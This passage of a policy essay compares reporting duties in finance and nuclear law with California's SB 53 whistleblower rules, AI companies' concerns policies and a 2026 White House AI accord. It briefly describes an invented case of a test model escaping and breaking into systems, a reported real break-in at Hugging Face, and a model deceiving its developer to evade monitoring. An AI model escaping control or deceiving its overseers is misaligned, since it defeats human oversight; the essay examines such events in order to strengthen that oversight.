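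The director must then contact the NRC within two days, by telephone or preferably by fax, and follow up in writing within 30 days. They may ask somebody else to send the notice but remain responsible for it. They do not have to report if they actually know that the NRC already has written notice. A director who knowingly and consciously fails to report faces a civil penalty, and a wilful violation can be a crime.

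The two days start only when the director is informed. Before that, the firm has up to 60 days from documenting a problem to work out how serious it is, and then five working days to inform a director or officer. If the evaluation takes longer than 60 days, the firm must send the NRC an interim report. The NRC may therefore hear of a defect more than two months after an engineer first documented it, even though Congress wrote "immediately".

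Companies that operate plants can satisfy Part 21 by reporting under other NRC rules, so it matters most for builders and suppliers of parts. The 1974 Act was already law during the troubles at Millstone and Davis-Besse, but no director's report brought either problem to light. The duty can't make directors report a problem if nobody below them has concluded that there is one.

| | Senior managers' disclosure rule | Nominated officer | 10 CFR Part 21 |
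|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Information that the regulator would reasonably expect to have | Knowledge, suspicion or reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering | Information reasonably indicating a defect or breach that could create a substantial safety hazard |
| Deadline | None in days; promptly for those responsible for reporting | As soon as practicable | Two days after a director or officer learns of it; written report within 30 days |
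| Recipient | FCA or PRA, and sometimes an exchange or foreign regulator | National Crime Agency | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Personal penalty | Fine or ban | Up to five years in prison, a fine or both | Civil penalty; criminal sanctions if wilful |

In the invented AI company, the team lead wants to wait three weeks before anyone hears about the break-in. Under a version of the senior managers' rule, nobody who knows about the logs would be senior enough to have the duty to tell the regulator. A version of Part 21 would give the company 60 days to evaluate the logs, so it could launch first. The money-laundering model works best here because it also binds the evaluator, who would have to tell the nominated officer at once. Waiting would then be a crime, so the team lead probably wouldn't ask the evaluator to do it.

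### Contact persons and a right to report

Data protection law has produced two roles that look similar but have no personal duty behind them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires public bodies, and companies that handle personal data on a large scale in certain ways, to appoint a data protection officer. This officer reports directly to the highest level of management and is the regulator's point of contact. The company may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it. The company, not the officer, must notify the regulator when personal data leaks, normally within 72 hours. The officer may consult the regulator and must cooperate with it, but commits no offence by staying silent if the board decides to hide a leak. This combination of good job protection and no penalty for silence is almost the reverse of the British reporting officer's position.

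Xinhua's *China issues regulations on network data security management* (2024) announced rules that took effect on 1 January 2025. Companies that handle "important data", roughly data whose leak could harm national security or the public, must put a member of management in charge of its security. That person has the right to report directly to the authorities on how secure the company's data is. Earlier draft Chinese rules, translated in DigiChina's *Translation*, had the person responsible for data security report directly to the head of the company.

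A manager can still choose not to use a right to report, and the Chinese officer has a reason not to. According to the National Law Review, people directly responsible for violations face fines of 10,000 to 1 million yuan. The manager in charge of data security may well be one of them, so reporting a failure could mean reporting themselves. British senior managers have the same problem, but they also face a penalty for concealment.

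### Too many reports

Critics of personal duties have a strong example in British money laundering law. If an officer can go to prison for reporting too little but faces no penalty for reporting too much, the safest course is to report everything. The authorities then have to search for the few important reports among many useless ones.

The authorities received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, or about 2,400 a day, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. Seven years earlier the total was 463,938. Growth has stopped for now, after a peak of about 901,000 in 2021–22, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*.

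The best evidence on quality comes from the Law Commission, which examined 563 requests for consent received over five days. About 15% did not meet the legal test of suspicion on the information given. One bank asked for consent to a payment of under £100 to an ordinary shop in Amsterdam because the customer might buy lawful items that a drug user could use. The bank froze the customer's account until it received an answer. In a separate case, a barrister had his personal and business accounts frozen at Christmas and was left with £20 in cash.

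Reporting officers came close to admitting what the critics allege when they told the Law Commission that fear of personal criminal liability often overrode their judgement. However, the sample consisted of requests for consent, which made up about 5% of all reports that year. People who ask for consent are also protecting themselves against a charge of handling criminal money, so the duty to report causes only part of their caution. The 15% figure can't be applied to the other reports, which need less work and mostly stay in a database until an investigator searches for a name or telephone number.

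The reports contributed to around 7,900 investigations and 1,400 convictions a year, according to a 2018 international evaluation cited by the Law Commission. In 2017–18, consent requests led the authorities to withhold £51.9 million from suspected criminals. The figure for 2023–24 was £240 million, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024*, which also credits better reporting for a rise in useful refusals. The agency is judging a system it runs, but the money is easier to verify than the quality of a report. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) gives a record £382.6 million for the following year, when firms made 57,666 requests for consent. Those requests led to 2,048 measures against assets, The Paypers reports, so the great majority ended without one.

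Officials still want fewer and better reports. The National Economic Crime Centre's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026* sets a goal of "more focused" reporting and less activity that firms undertake mainly for compliance. Court rulings can lead firms to report more. Clifford Chance's *NCA annual report highlights* (2025) predicted more defensive reports after the Court of Appeal confirmed in June 2024 how broadly the law defines criminal property. The total number of reports fell slightly that financial year, though firms may have needed longer to react.

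The flood of reports is mostly a result of how Parliament wrote this duty. It sets a very low threshold for reporting, covers crimes of every size, makes failure to report punishable by prison, and applies to thousands of firms that process enormous numbers of payments. Part 21 also imposes a personal duty, but directors have to report only substantial safety hazards. A regulator that supervises a few dozen companies could also read every report.

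A higher threshold delays reports, because someone has to find out whether the facts meet it. Part 21 produces clearer reports, but it allows 60 days for evaluation. For a danger that could spread in hours, a better design might require a short notice within a day or two of any event on a written list, and a full analysis later. Staff can check a list more quickly than they can decide whether they feel suspicious. The Law Commission considered listing crimes for money laundering reports but found the lists unworkable, because there are so many offences and even a trivial one can point to a serious criminal. It recommended official guidance on what suspicion means and a standard online form instead.

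Officers also need some protection when they decide not to report. The FCA counts reasonable enquiry in a manager's favour, so an officer who looks into a concern and records why it does not need reporting has less reason to report it anyway. Officers who report in good faith need protection too, and British law protects people from civil claims by the customer when they request consent in good faith.

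### An officer whom staff avoid

The other objection is that the duty could leave the officer knowing less. An engineer with a half-formed worry might discuss it with a safety officer who can keep a confidence. If the officer must pass serious matters to a regulator, the engineer may wait until they are certain or say nothing, and managers may stop inviting the officer to meetings. A company with an open culture has more to lose in this way than Blue Bell, whose managers told the board very little about listeria.

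Legislators can respond by placing a duty on staff as well. A British bank clerk who hides a suspicion from the nominated officer commits a crime, so staying silent is no safer than reporting it. Under the FCA's milder approach, a senior manager breaches the conduct rules by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that staff pass on anything reportable they learn. Both approaches work badly for vague worries, because staff can always say they had no real suspicion.

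Protection from colleagues matters at least as much. The FCA lists it as misconduct to cause a colleague significant detriment for complying with the disclosure rule or using the firm's whistleblowing procedures. Under Part 21, people who have no duty to report a defect can still report it to the NRC, which will withhold their identity as far as the law allows. This protects them only if officials keep their identity secret, and Japanese officials let TEPCO learn who had complained about its cracked reactor.

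It also helps to give staff somebody else to consult. Lawyers can partly fill this role, because the FCA's disclosure rule doesn't require managers to disclose confidential legal advice, though they must still report the underlying facts. An employee concerns programme like those at American nuclear plants could do the same for engineers, provided its staff explain at the start what they can keep confidential and what they must pass on.

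No one knows how often a reporting duty stops staff from speaking up. British banks alone send more than 700,000 suspicious activity reports a year, but this is weak evidence that their employees keep talking to the nominated officer, because software generates many of the alerts behind the reports. The money-laundering duty is the strongest of the three and produces by far the most reports, but almost all of them are about customers, who are easier to report than colleagues. A clerk risks little by reporting a stranger's odd payment, while an evaluator who reports a dangerous test is accusing a team lead they work beside.

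## Anonymous internal reports under California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest AI developers to let some of their staff report concerns anonymously. An evaluator who is reluctant to accuse a team lead openly might prefer this option. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the whole act, and Counsel Stack (2025) reproduces the part on reporting, section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code.

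SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance practices, and to follow it. Outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its framework, so the state depends heavily on employees to report when it doesn't.

### Who can report, and what

The whistleblower rules apply to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only large frontier developers must provide the anonymous channel. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

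Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders disagree about which ones the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI a large one. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* treats Anthropic as covered too.

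The channel is for covered employees, who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this definition could include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be a critical safety incident. It could also be limited to the few people who work on catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide. The evaluator in the invented case would qualify on almost any reading.

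Covered employees can report a violation of the act's rules for companies, such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the published framework. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a human directs does not count, even if it causes that much harm.

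Other employees still have some protection under an older provision, section 1102.5, which covers any employee in California who reports a violation of the law, now including violations of SB 53. It does not protect an employee who warns of a danger that is legal. Contractors generally have neither this protection nor SB 53's, though LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court that they are an employee.

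The evaluator's logs show a break-in that harmed nobody, far short of 50 deaths. The evaluator could argue that the escape reveals a foreseeable risk of something much worse, but the company's own framework probably provides a stronger basis for a report. If the company promised in it to keep test models off the internet and to stop a test after an escape, it has broken its framework and therefore the law. Staff at a company with a vaguer framework would have fewer violations to report.

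### Protection from retaliation

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports one of these concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The evaluator's conversation with the team lead is therefore already protected. The section does not list journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives companies' incident reports, although employees can report violations of the law to that office under the older provision.

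Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and whether "Attorney General" means the California or the U.S. Attorney General. The first doubt is reasonable, but the second is slight because the act also requires the Attorney General to report annually to the state legislature.

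An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but must show that their report more likely than not contributed to how the company treated them. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Under a rule like this, HBOS would have had to prove that Paul Moore lost his job because of its reorganisation and not because of his warnings.

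A judge can also order temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether refusing it would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Luskin objects that the act doesn't mention back pay or damages, which other whistleblower laws specify. LawAI is less worried because it expects employees to be able to claim damages under the rest of the Labor Code. Both would probably agree that the state's own fine for retaliation is trivial. It is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

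### A channel without an owner

A large frontier developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or violation. Each month the company must update the employee on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of those people of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

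The act does not require a company to make a particular person responsible for this process. It has no equivalent of a British bank's nominated officer, so if reports go unread, no individual has breached a personal legal duty. It also has no rule on who investigates reports or whether investigators must be independent of the people building the models. LawAI points out that a company could put its lawyers in charge of the channel, though their duty is to the company, or choose an executive whom a report might accuse.

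The exception for accused officers releases the company from its duty to share the report with them, but doesn't forbid the company to share it or to let them supervise the investigation. It also applies only if the employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director. If the evaluator writes only that the tests should have stopped, the head of research, if an officer, will receive the report along with the other officers and directors.

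Anonymity has limits too. According to LawAI, companies can probably work out who wrote many of the reports, particularly if they open the channel only to covered employees, and the act doesn't explicitly bar them from trying. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* observes that people who eventually go to the press have usually raised the matter informally first, often more than once. The evaluator also raised the matter informally first, so if an anonymous report about those logs arrives the next morning, the team lead will know who wrote it. An anonymous channel works best for somebody who hasn't yet told their boss, but most conscientious people tell their boss first.

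LawAI also noticed that under the act, employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry can use the channel properly, have their identity exposed, and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punishes them.

SB 53's largest penalty, up to $1 million per violation, does not clearly apply to a company that fails to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The penalty covers failures to publish required documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. The duty to provide the channel is in a different part of the act and isn't on that list. A company that promises such a channel in its framework could still be liable for breaking that promise.

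### What the deadlines allow

Suppose that an employee reports anonymously on 2 January 2027, that the event is a critical safety incident, and that the company discovers it through the report. Under the act as California passed it, the latest dates would be these:

| Latest date | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Tell a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
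| 17 January | Report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services |
| 2 February | Give the employee a first monthly update |
| 2 March | Give the employee a second update |
| 31 March | Share the report and the company's response with officers and directors |

The directors might not hear of the incident until 88 days after the employee reported it and 73 days after the state learned of it. Executives would probably know much sooner, because somebody has to prepare the report to the state. A sensible company would tell its directors at once, but the act doesn't require it to, even for an incident serious enough to report to the state.

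The wait could be even longer if "each quarter" means each calendar quarter. A company that briefed its directors on 15 January could then wait 165 days, until 30 June, to tell them about a report made on 16 January. Quarterly sharing is more frequent than a fund compliance officer's yearly meeting with the independent directors, but under SB 53 the same information goes to both the directors and the executives they are supposed to oversee.

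The company has 24 hours to report an imminent danger to an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". The company has to choose the authority, which could be a police force or a public safety agency. In its analysis of the pending bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that this warning does not replace the report to the Office of Emergency Services, which is still due within 15 days. New York's equivalent law, the RAISE Act, allows 72 hours for incident reports. If the event also met New York's definitions, the report there would be due by 5 January.

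Trade associations objected that a company may not know all the facts after 15 days. This is true, but the report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, and the company can amend it later. A bigger problem is that the 15 days start at discovery, which the act doesn't define. A company could argue that an anonymous message is only an allegation, and that it discovers an incident only when its own investigation confirms one.

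### When a break-in does not count

Many alarming events never start either of the state's deadlines. For a company's duty to report, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

1. Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
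4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The invented break-in injured nobody, so only the last item could apply, and it would apply only if the company concluded that the model had deceived it. A team lead who wants to wait three weeks could easily conclude instead that the model had merely found a hole in the test environment.

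This gap mattered in July 2026, when SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

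An employee can still report such an event through the anonymous channel as a breach of the framework or a sign of a larger danger. But because the event is not a reportable incident, the state has no 15-day deadline to enforce, and the quarterly briefing is the only deadline for informing anyone above those who run the channel.

### The people and dangers left out

The bill Wiener introduced was broader than the one that passed. San Francisco Public Press compared the versions and found that early drafts protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to employees in safety roles. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) lost their protection.

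A non-disclosure agreement can stop an outside evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator, or even to the developer's own board. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch consider this especially damaging because outside evaluators lack the developer's incentive to launch.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that the narrowing was a compromise. Gandhi argued that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. That is a fair argument against protecting every leak to a newspaper, but it doesn't justify keeping contractors out of an internal channel, because a contractor who writes to the developer reveals nothing to anyone outside it. Covered employees' reports to the Attorney General are also exempt from California's public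 records law. LawAI offers a better defence, that the people responsible for these risks are best able to judge them, so their reports should be well informed. This supports giving them priority, but it doesn't explain why an equally well-informed contractor should have no protection.

Critics also think the law's threshold for danger is too high. LawAI complains that an employee has no protected right to warn the government about a legal activity that might kill 49 people, and says that whistleblower laws elsewhere, including New York's, cover a serious danger to one person. It also objects to the single-incident rule, since a model could contribute to hundreds of deaths in separate events. Luskin objects to the exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing nuclear tests in Nevada that were lawful but harmed people's health.

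San Francisco Public Press goes further and describes employees as unprotected until harm has occurred, unless they can predict a catastrophe. But reports of danger are most of what section 1107.1 protects. The list of incidents that have already caused harm mainly determines what the company must report and which employees are covered. Luskin similarly suggests that an employee would have to demonstrate a catastrophic risk, but the law requires only reasonable cause to believe in one, a test LawAI considers friendly to whistleblowers. Still, nervous engineers will find it hard to estimate whether a flaw could kill more than 50 people, and many will decide not to try.

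Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that, as far as he knew, the act was the first to protect reports of unsafe practices that may be legal. The newspaper found federal laws for aviation, cars and railways that already do so. Those laws have no threshold of 50 casualties, and they also cover contractors. The state's trade associations, by contrast, told the Assembly committee that existing whistleblower law was enough and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, especially in research, where experts disagree about what is risky. But existing law protects reports of illegality, and much of what worries AI safety staff is legal.

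Ganz and Koch's most important objection is that the burden of reporting falls on employees rather than the company. If a company finds that a model it has released poses a new catastrophic risk, it generally has no duty to tell the state until harm occurs or the model deceives it in the way the act describes. A covered employee may tell the state, at some risk to their career. Large developers do have to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but management writes those summaries, and anonymous reports are supposed to be a check on what management tells the state.

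### How the companies run their channels

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) fills in details that the act leaves open. The company's Compliance team runs an anonymous service, the Integrity Line, which takes written and spoken reports. OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify reporters and can ask them questions without learning who they are. The policy covers contractors and other outside workers as well as employees, so it is broader than SB 53.

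OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. An investigator gathers evidence and interviews people, and the reporter normally hears back within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

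Separating safety concerns from misconduct makes sense because many safety concerns are disagreements about risk, and treating each one as possible misconduct would make colleagues defensive. But the two categories overlap. OpenAI gives non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published safety rules, as an example of a safety concern. If those rules are also the framework that SB 53 requires, breaking them is illegal, and OpenAI classes violations of AI safety law as misconduct. The act also requires monthly updates on the company's "investigation". OpenAI could argue that its safety review counts as one, but an employee can't tell from the policy which procedure their report will follow.

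*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, called the revised policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has made public. AIWI counted eight of its thirteen recommendations for the previous version as wholly or partly followed, although OpenAI said the revision was already under way. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance, since the legal team had been heavily involved before. It found no explicit commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports for officers and directors, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things in practice, and SB 53 requires the first two regardless, but employees would be more likely to trust these measures if the policy described them.

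AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes a policy under which anonymous reports about breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, go to a Responsible Scaling Officer, so staff know who is supposed to act. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, held that role in December 2025. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president, which addresses the obvious conflict of interest. But the president is also a senior executive, so the policy doesn't appear to provide an independent recipient for concerns about the leadership as a whole. The published policy doesn't cover other kinds of wrongdoing, which Anthropic handles under separate rules.

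In January 2026 AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies. Google had said in the survey behind Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that its code of conduct was public and that several internal policies covered whistleblowing. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, with a maximum of 10 for any single item. These scores are best treated as a starting point because they predate OpenAI's revision of its policy and were given before SB 53 took effect.

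No official figures show how often employees have used the new rules. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report on covered employees' disclosures, with the information combined and names removed. The report will cover only disclosures that the Attorney General's office has reviewed, so the public would have no way of knowing how many anonymous warnings a company receives internally.

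### Do internal hotlines work?

Other industries have used anonymous hotlines for decades, and the largest study of them is fairly encouraging. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses more than a million reports from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for American businesses, including Anthropic. Companies whose staff used the system one standard deviation more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. They also tended to face fewer and smaller government fines.

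A large number of reports therefore seems a good sign, and a board that is reassured by receiving none is probably mistaken. As with banks' risk officers, it is less clear that the hotline caused the improvement, since a company whose managers listen to staff may both receive more reports and break fewer laws. Many of the reports concerned ordinary workplace matters such as harassment, which the people reading them understood. Understanding a report about a model's behaviour takes far more technical knowledge.

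For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by contacting them with inquiries about apparent misconduct. At about a fifth of the companies he met an obstacle, such as a disconnected telephone number or an email address that rejected messages. Their directors presumably believed that the hotlines worked. An AI developer could likewise believe that it complies with SB 53 when its reporting channel is broken. The cheapest safeguard is to have somebody outside the team that runs the channel send it a test report every few months.

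Employees can face retaliation even when an internal reporting channel works. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme showing that about 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, while people who had reported internally accounted for 95% of documented retaliation cases. Some of that difference is inevitable, since a company can only punish somebody it knows about. The two percentages also describe different groups of people, so they don't show how likely an internal reporter is to face retaliation. They are still a good reason to care whether reporters stay anonymous when a powerful person wants to identify them.

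### The letters at Barclays

In June 2016 Barclays received two anonymous letters about a senior employee it had recently hired. The letters questioned the employee's past conduct and criticised the chief executive, Jes Staley, who had worked with the employee at a previous bank. Staley considered the letters an unfair personal attack and asked the bank's security team to find out who had written one of them.

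Colleagues told Staley that this was inappropriate, and the attempt stopped. Some weeks later Staley asked again, mistakenly believing that the bank's compliance staff no longer objected. The security team got help from an American law enforcement agency but never identified the writer. The board learned of it in early 2017, after an employee raised the matter.

In May 2018 the FCA and PRA fined Staley £642,430, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. The regulators found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence. In their view, a chief executive criticised in a letter has a conflict of interest and should keep well away from the bank's response. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job until 2021.

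Staley's case is a very hard test of protections for anonymous reports, because the person who wanted the writer's name ran the company, commanded its investigators and sincerely thought the complaint was malicious. SB 53 would not require an AI company to show such a chief executive a report that accused them. But if they saw it anyway, the act does not explicitly forbid them from asking the security team to trace the writer, and the employee would have a claim only once the company had retaliated. The British regulators could punish Staley's attempt to identify the writer without any retaliation or identified victim, because the conduct rules applied to him personally.

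Britain also requires firms to make a named person responsible for the channel. Since March 2016, larger banks and investment firms, and most insurers, have had to appoint a whistleblowers' champion, normally a non-executive director. The champion is responsible for the independence and effectiveness of the firm's whistleblowing arrangements, including the protection of people who use them. The board receives a report on those arrangements at least once a year. If the firm loses an employment tribunal case to a whistleblower who suffered for speaking up, it must tell the FCA. The role is a prescribed responsibility under the SM&CR, so the regulator knows which director to question if the arrangements fail.

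Barclays was already subject to the rule on champions when the letters arrived, although the detailed rules on whistleblowing procedures took effect only that September. Having a champion did not stop Staley from going directly to the security team. A champion oversees the system and does not have to read individual reports, which suits a bank that receives thousands of complaints a year about expenses and bullying. In the invented AI company, a champion who saw only annual figures would learn about the evaluator's logs long after the launch. To help in that case, the champion would have to see every serious safety report within a day or two, and security staff would need standing instructions to refuse any request to identify the author, even from the chief executive.

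## What AI developers have today

AI developers have designed most of their own safety roles, and they rarely state in their published documents who can dismiss the people who hold them. In September 2026, six American companies promised the White House that they would adopt a common set of arrangements. These resemble the arrangements that the law requires of banks and nuclear plants, but the companies' promises have no similar legal backing.

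### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, three of the six had recently disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems. The accord asks for four layers of protection:

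1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

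The board committee is the most useful of these. Blue Bell's directors had no food safety committee and heard only what managers chose to tell them. A committee that hears from three sources, one of them outside the company, has a fair chance of noticing when the sources' accounts differ.

The internal team's position is less certain. Under the accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), companies are to "empower" the team. The accord does not specify who appoints the team's head, sets their pay or can dismiss them, so the chief executive may do all three. The committee must receive the team's reports, but the team has no right to meet the directors without management. The accord also does not name a responsible individual or require companies to send anything to a regulator.

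It also does not settle who hires the outside auditor. American law requires the independent directors on a listed company's audit committee to choose, pay and oversee the firm that audits the company's accounts, because auditors may want to please whoever hired them. The same rule would suit safety auditors.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls.

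The commitment on directors is weaker. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a committee could first meet on the day the standards take effect, before any audit is finished.

The December statement also changes the internal team's job. In September the team was to check the controls, but in December it was to "monitor model safety", which the controls themselves do. Every signatory that trains frontier models already has staff who monitor them. A company could therefore meet the deadline by renaming an existing team, and nobody inside the company would check that team's work.

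The accord has no penalties, but its text leaves open the possibility of later legislation. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

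California's SB 53 penalises companies that break the safety frameworks it requires them to publish, so a signatory could give its promises legal force today by writing the four layers into its framework. A company that intends to keep the promises would lose little by doing this, and refusing would suggest that it may not intend to keep them.

### What binding rules say about individuals

The European Union goes furthest towards identifying responsible people. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it offers developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Commitment 8 requires a signatory to define who is responsible for "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Code presumes that a large company has done this if it assigns four responsibilities:

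| Responsibility | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risk | Executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, who tells the board whether the system works |

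Banks use much the same arrangement, which auditors call the Three Lines Model. Staff who run the business are responsible for managing its risks, a second group supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check both groups. Schuett describes the model as especially popular in finance.

The Code's best provision separates monitoring from research. A head of research who also monitors research risk has conflicting duties whenever a launch looks unsafe. Neither the accord nor California's act includes such a provision.

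The Code still lets a company adopt another structure if it can justify it, and does not require that the board alone decide the monitoring executive's pay or dismissal. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that each signatory also decides how to organise its assurance. But the framework each company gives the European AI Office must describe how the company has divided these responsibilities, so the regulator can find out whom to question. This was the most useful feature of the British responsibilities map.

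If a developer breaks the AI Act, the penalty falls on the company. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 8, and Meta refused to sign.

In the United States, the states have made the binding rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government has focused on removing rules it considers burdensome while states continue to pass them. In September 2026, the sponsors of three state laws called recent incidents with AI agents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*.

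SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices. Those practices could include a responsible officer, but a committee or a procedure would also meet the requirement, and developers need not name anyone. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to use any.

New York came closer to requiring a responsible person. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel to ensure compliance. The governor and legislators then agreed to rewrite the act along the lines of California's, which has no such requirement. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. That department already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to appoint a chief information security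 officer, who must report to the board in writing at least once a year, and this rule could serve as a model for AI developers.

Illinois's SB 315 focuses on audits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The requirement is much firmer than the accord's promise to hire an auditor, but it starts a year later and checks the company rather than holding one person responsible. None of the three states has copied the British system of personal accountability.

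### Anthropic's proposal for a responsible officer

In July 2025, two months before California's legislature passed SB 53, Anthropic published its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which calls for a law requiring every large developer to identify "a primarily responsible corporate officer" for carrying out its safety framework. Each developer would also have to describe how employees can raise concerns, and confirm before each launch that it had put its safety framework into practice. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations that a developer failed to correct within 30 days.

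This two-page proposal gives the officer a title but sets no rules on appointment, pay or dismissal, doesn't guarantee access to the board, and doesn't personally require the officer to report anything to a regulator. The American rule for investment advisers similarly requires a compliance officer but lets the firm decide the officer's position.

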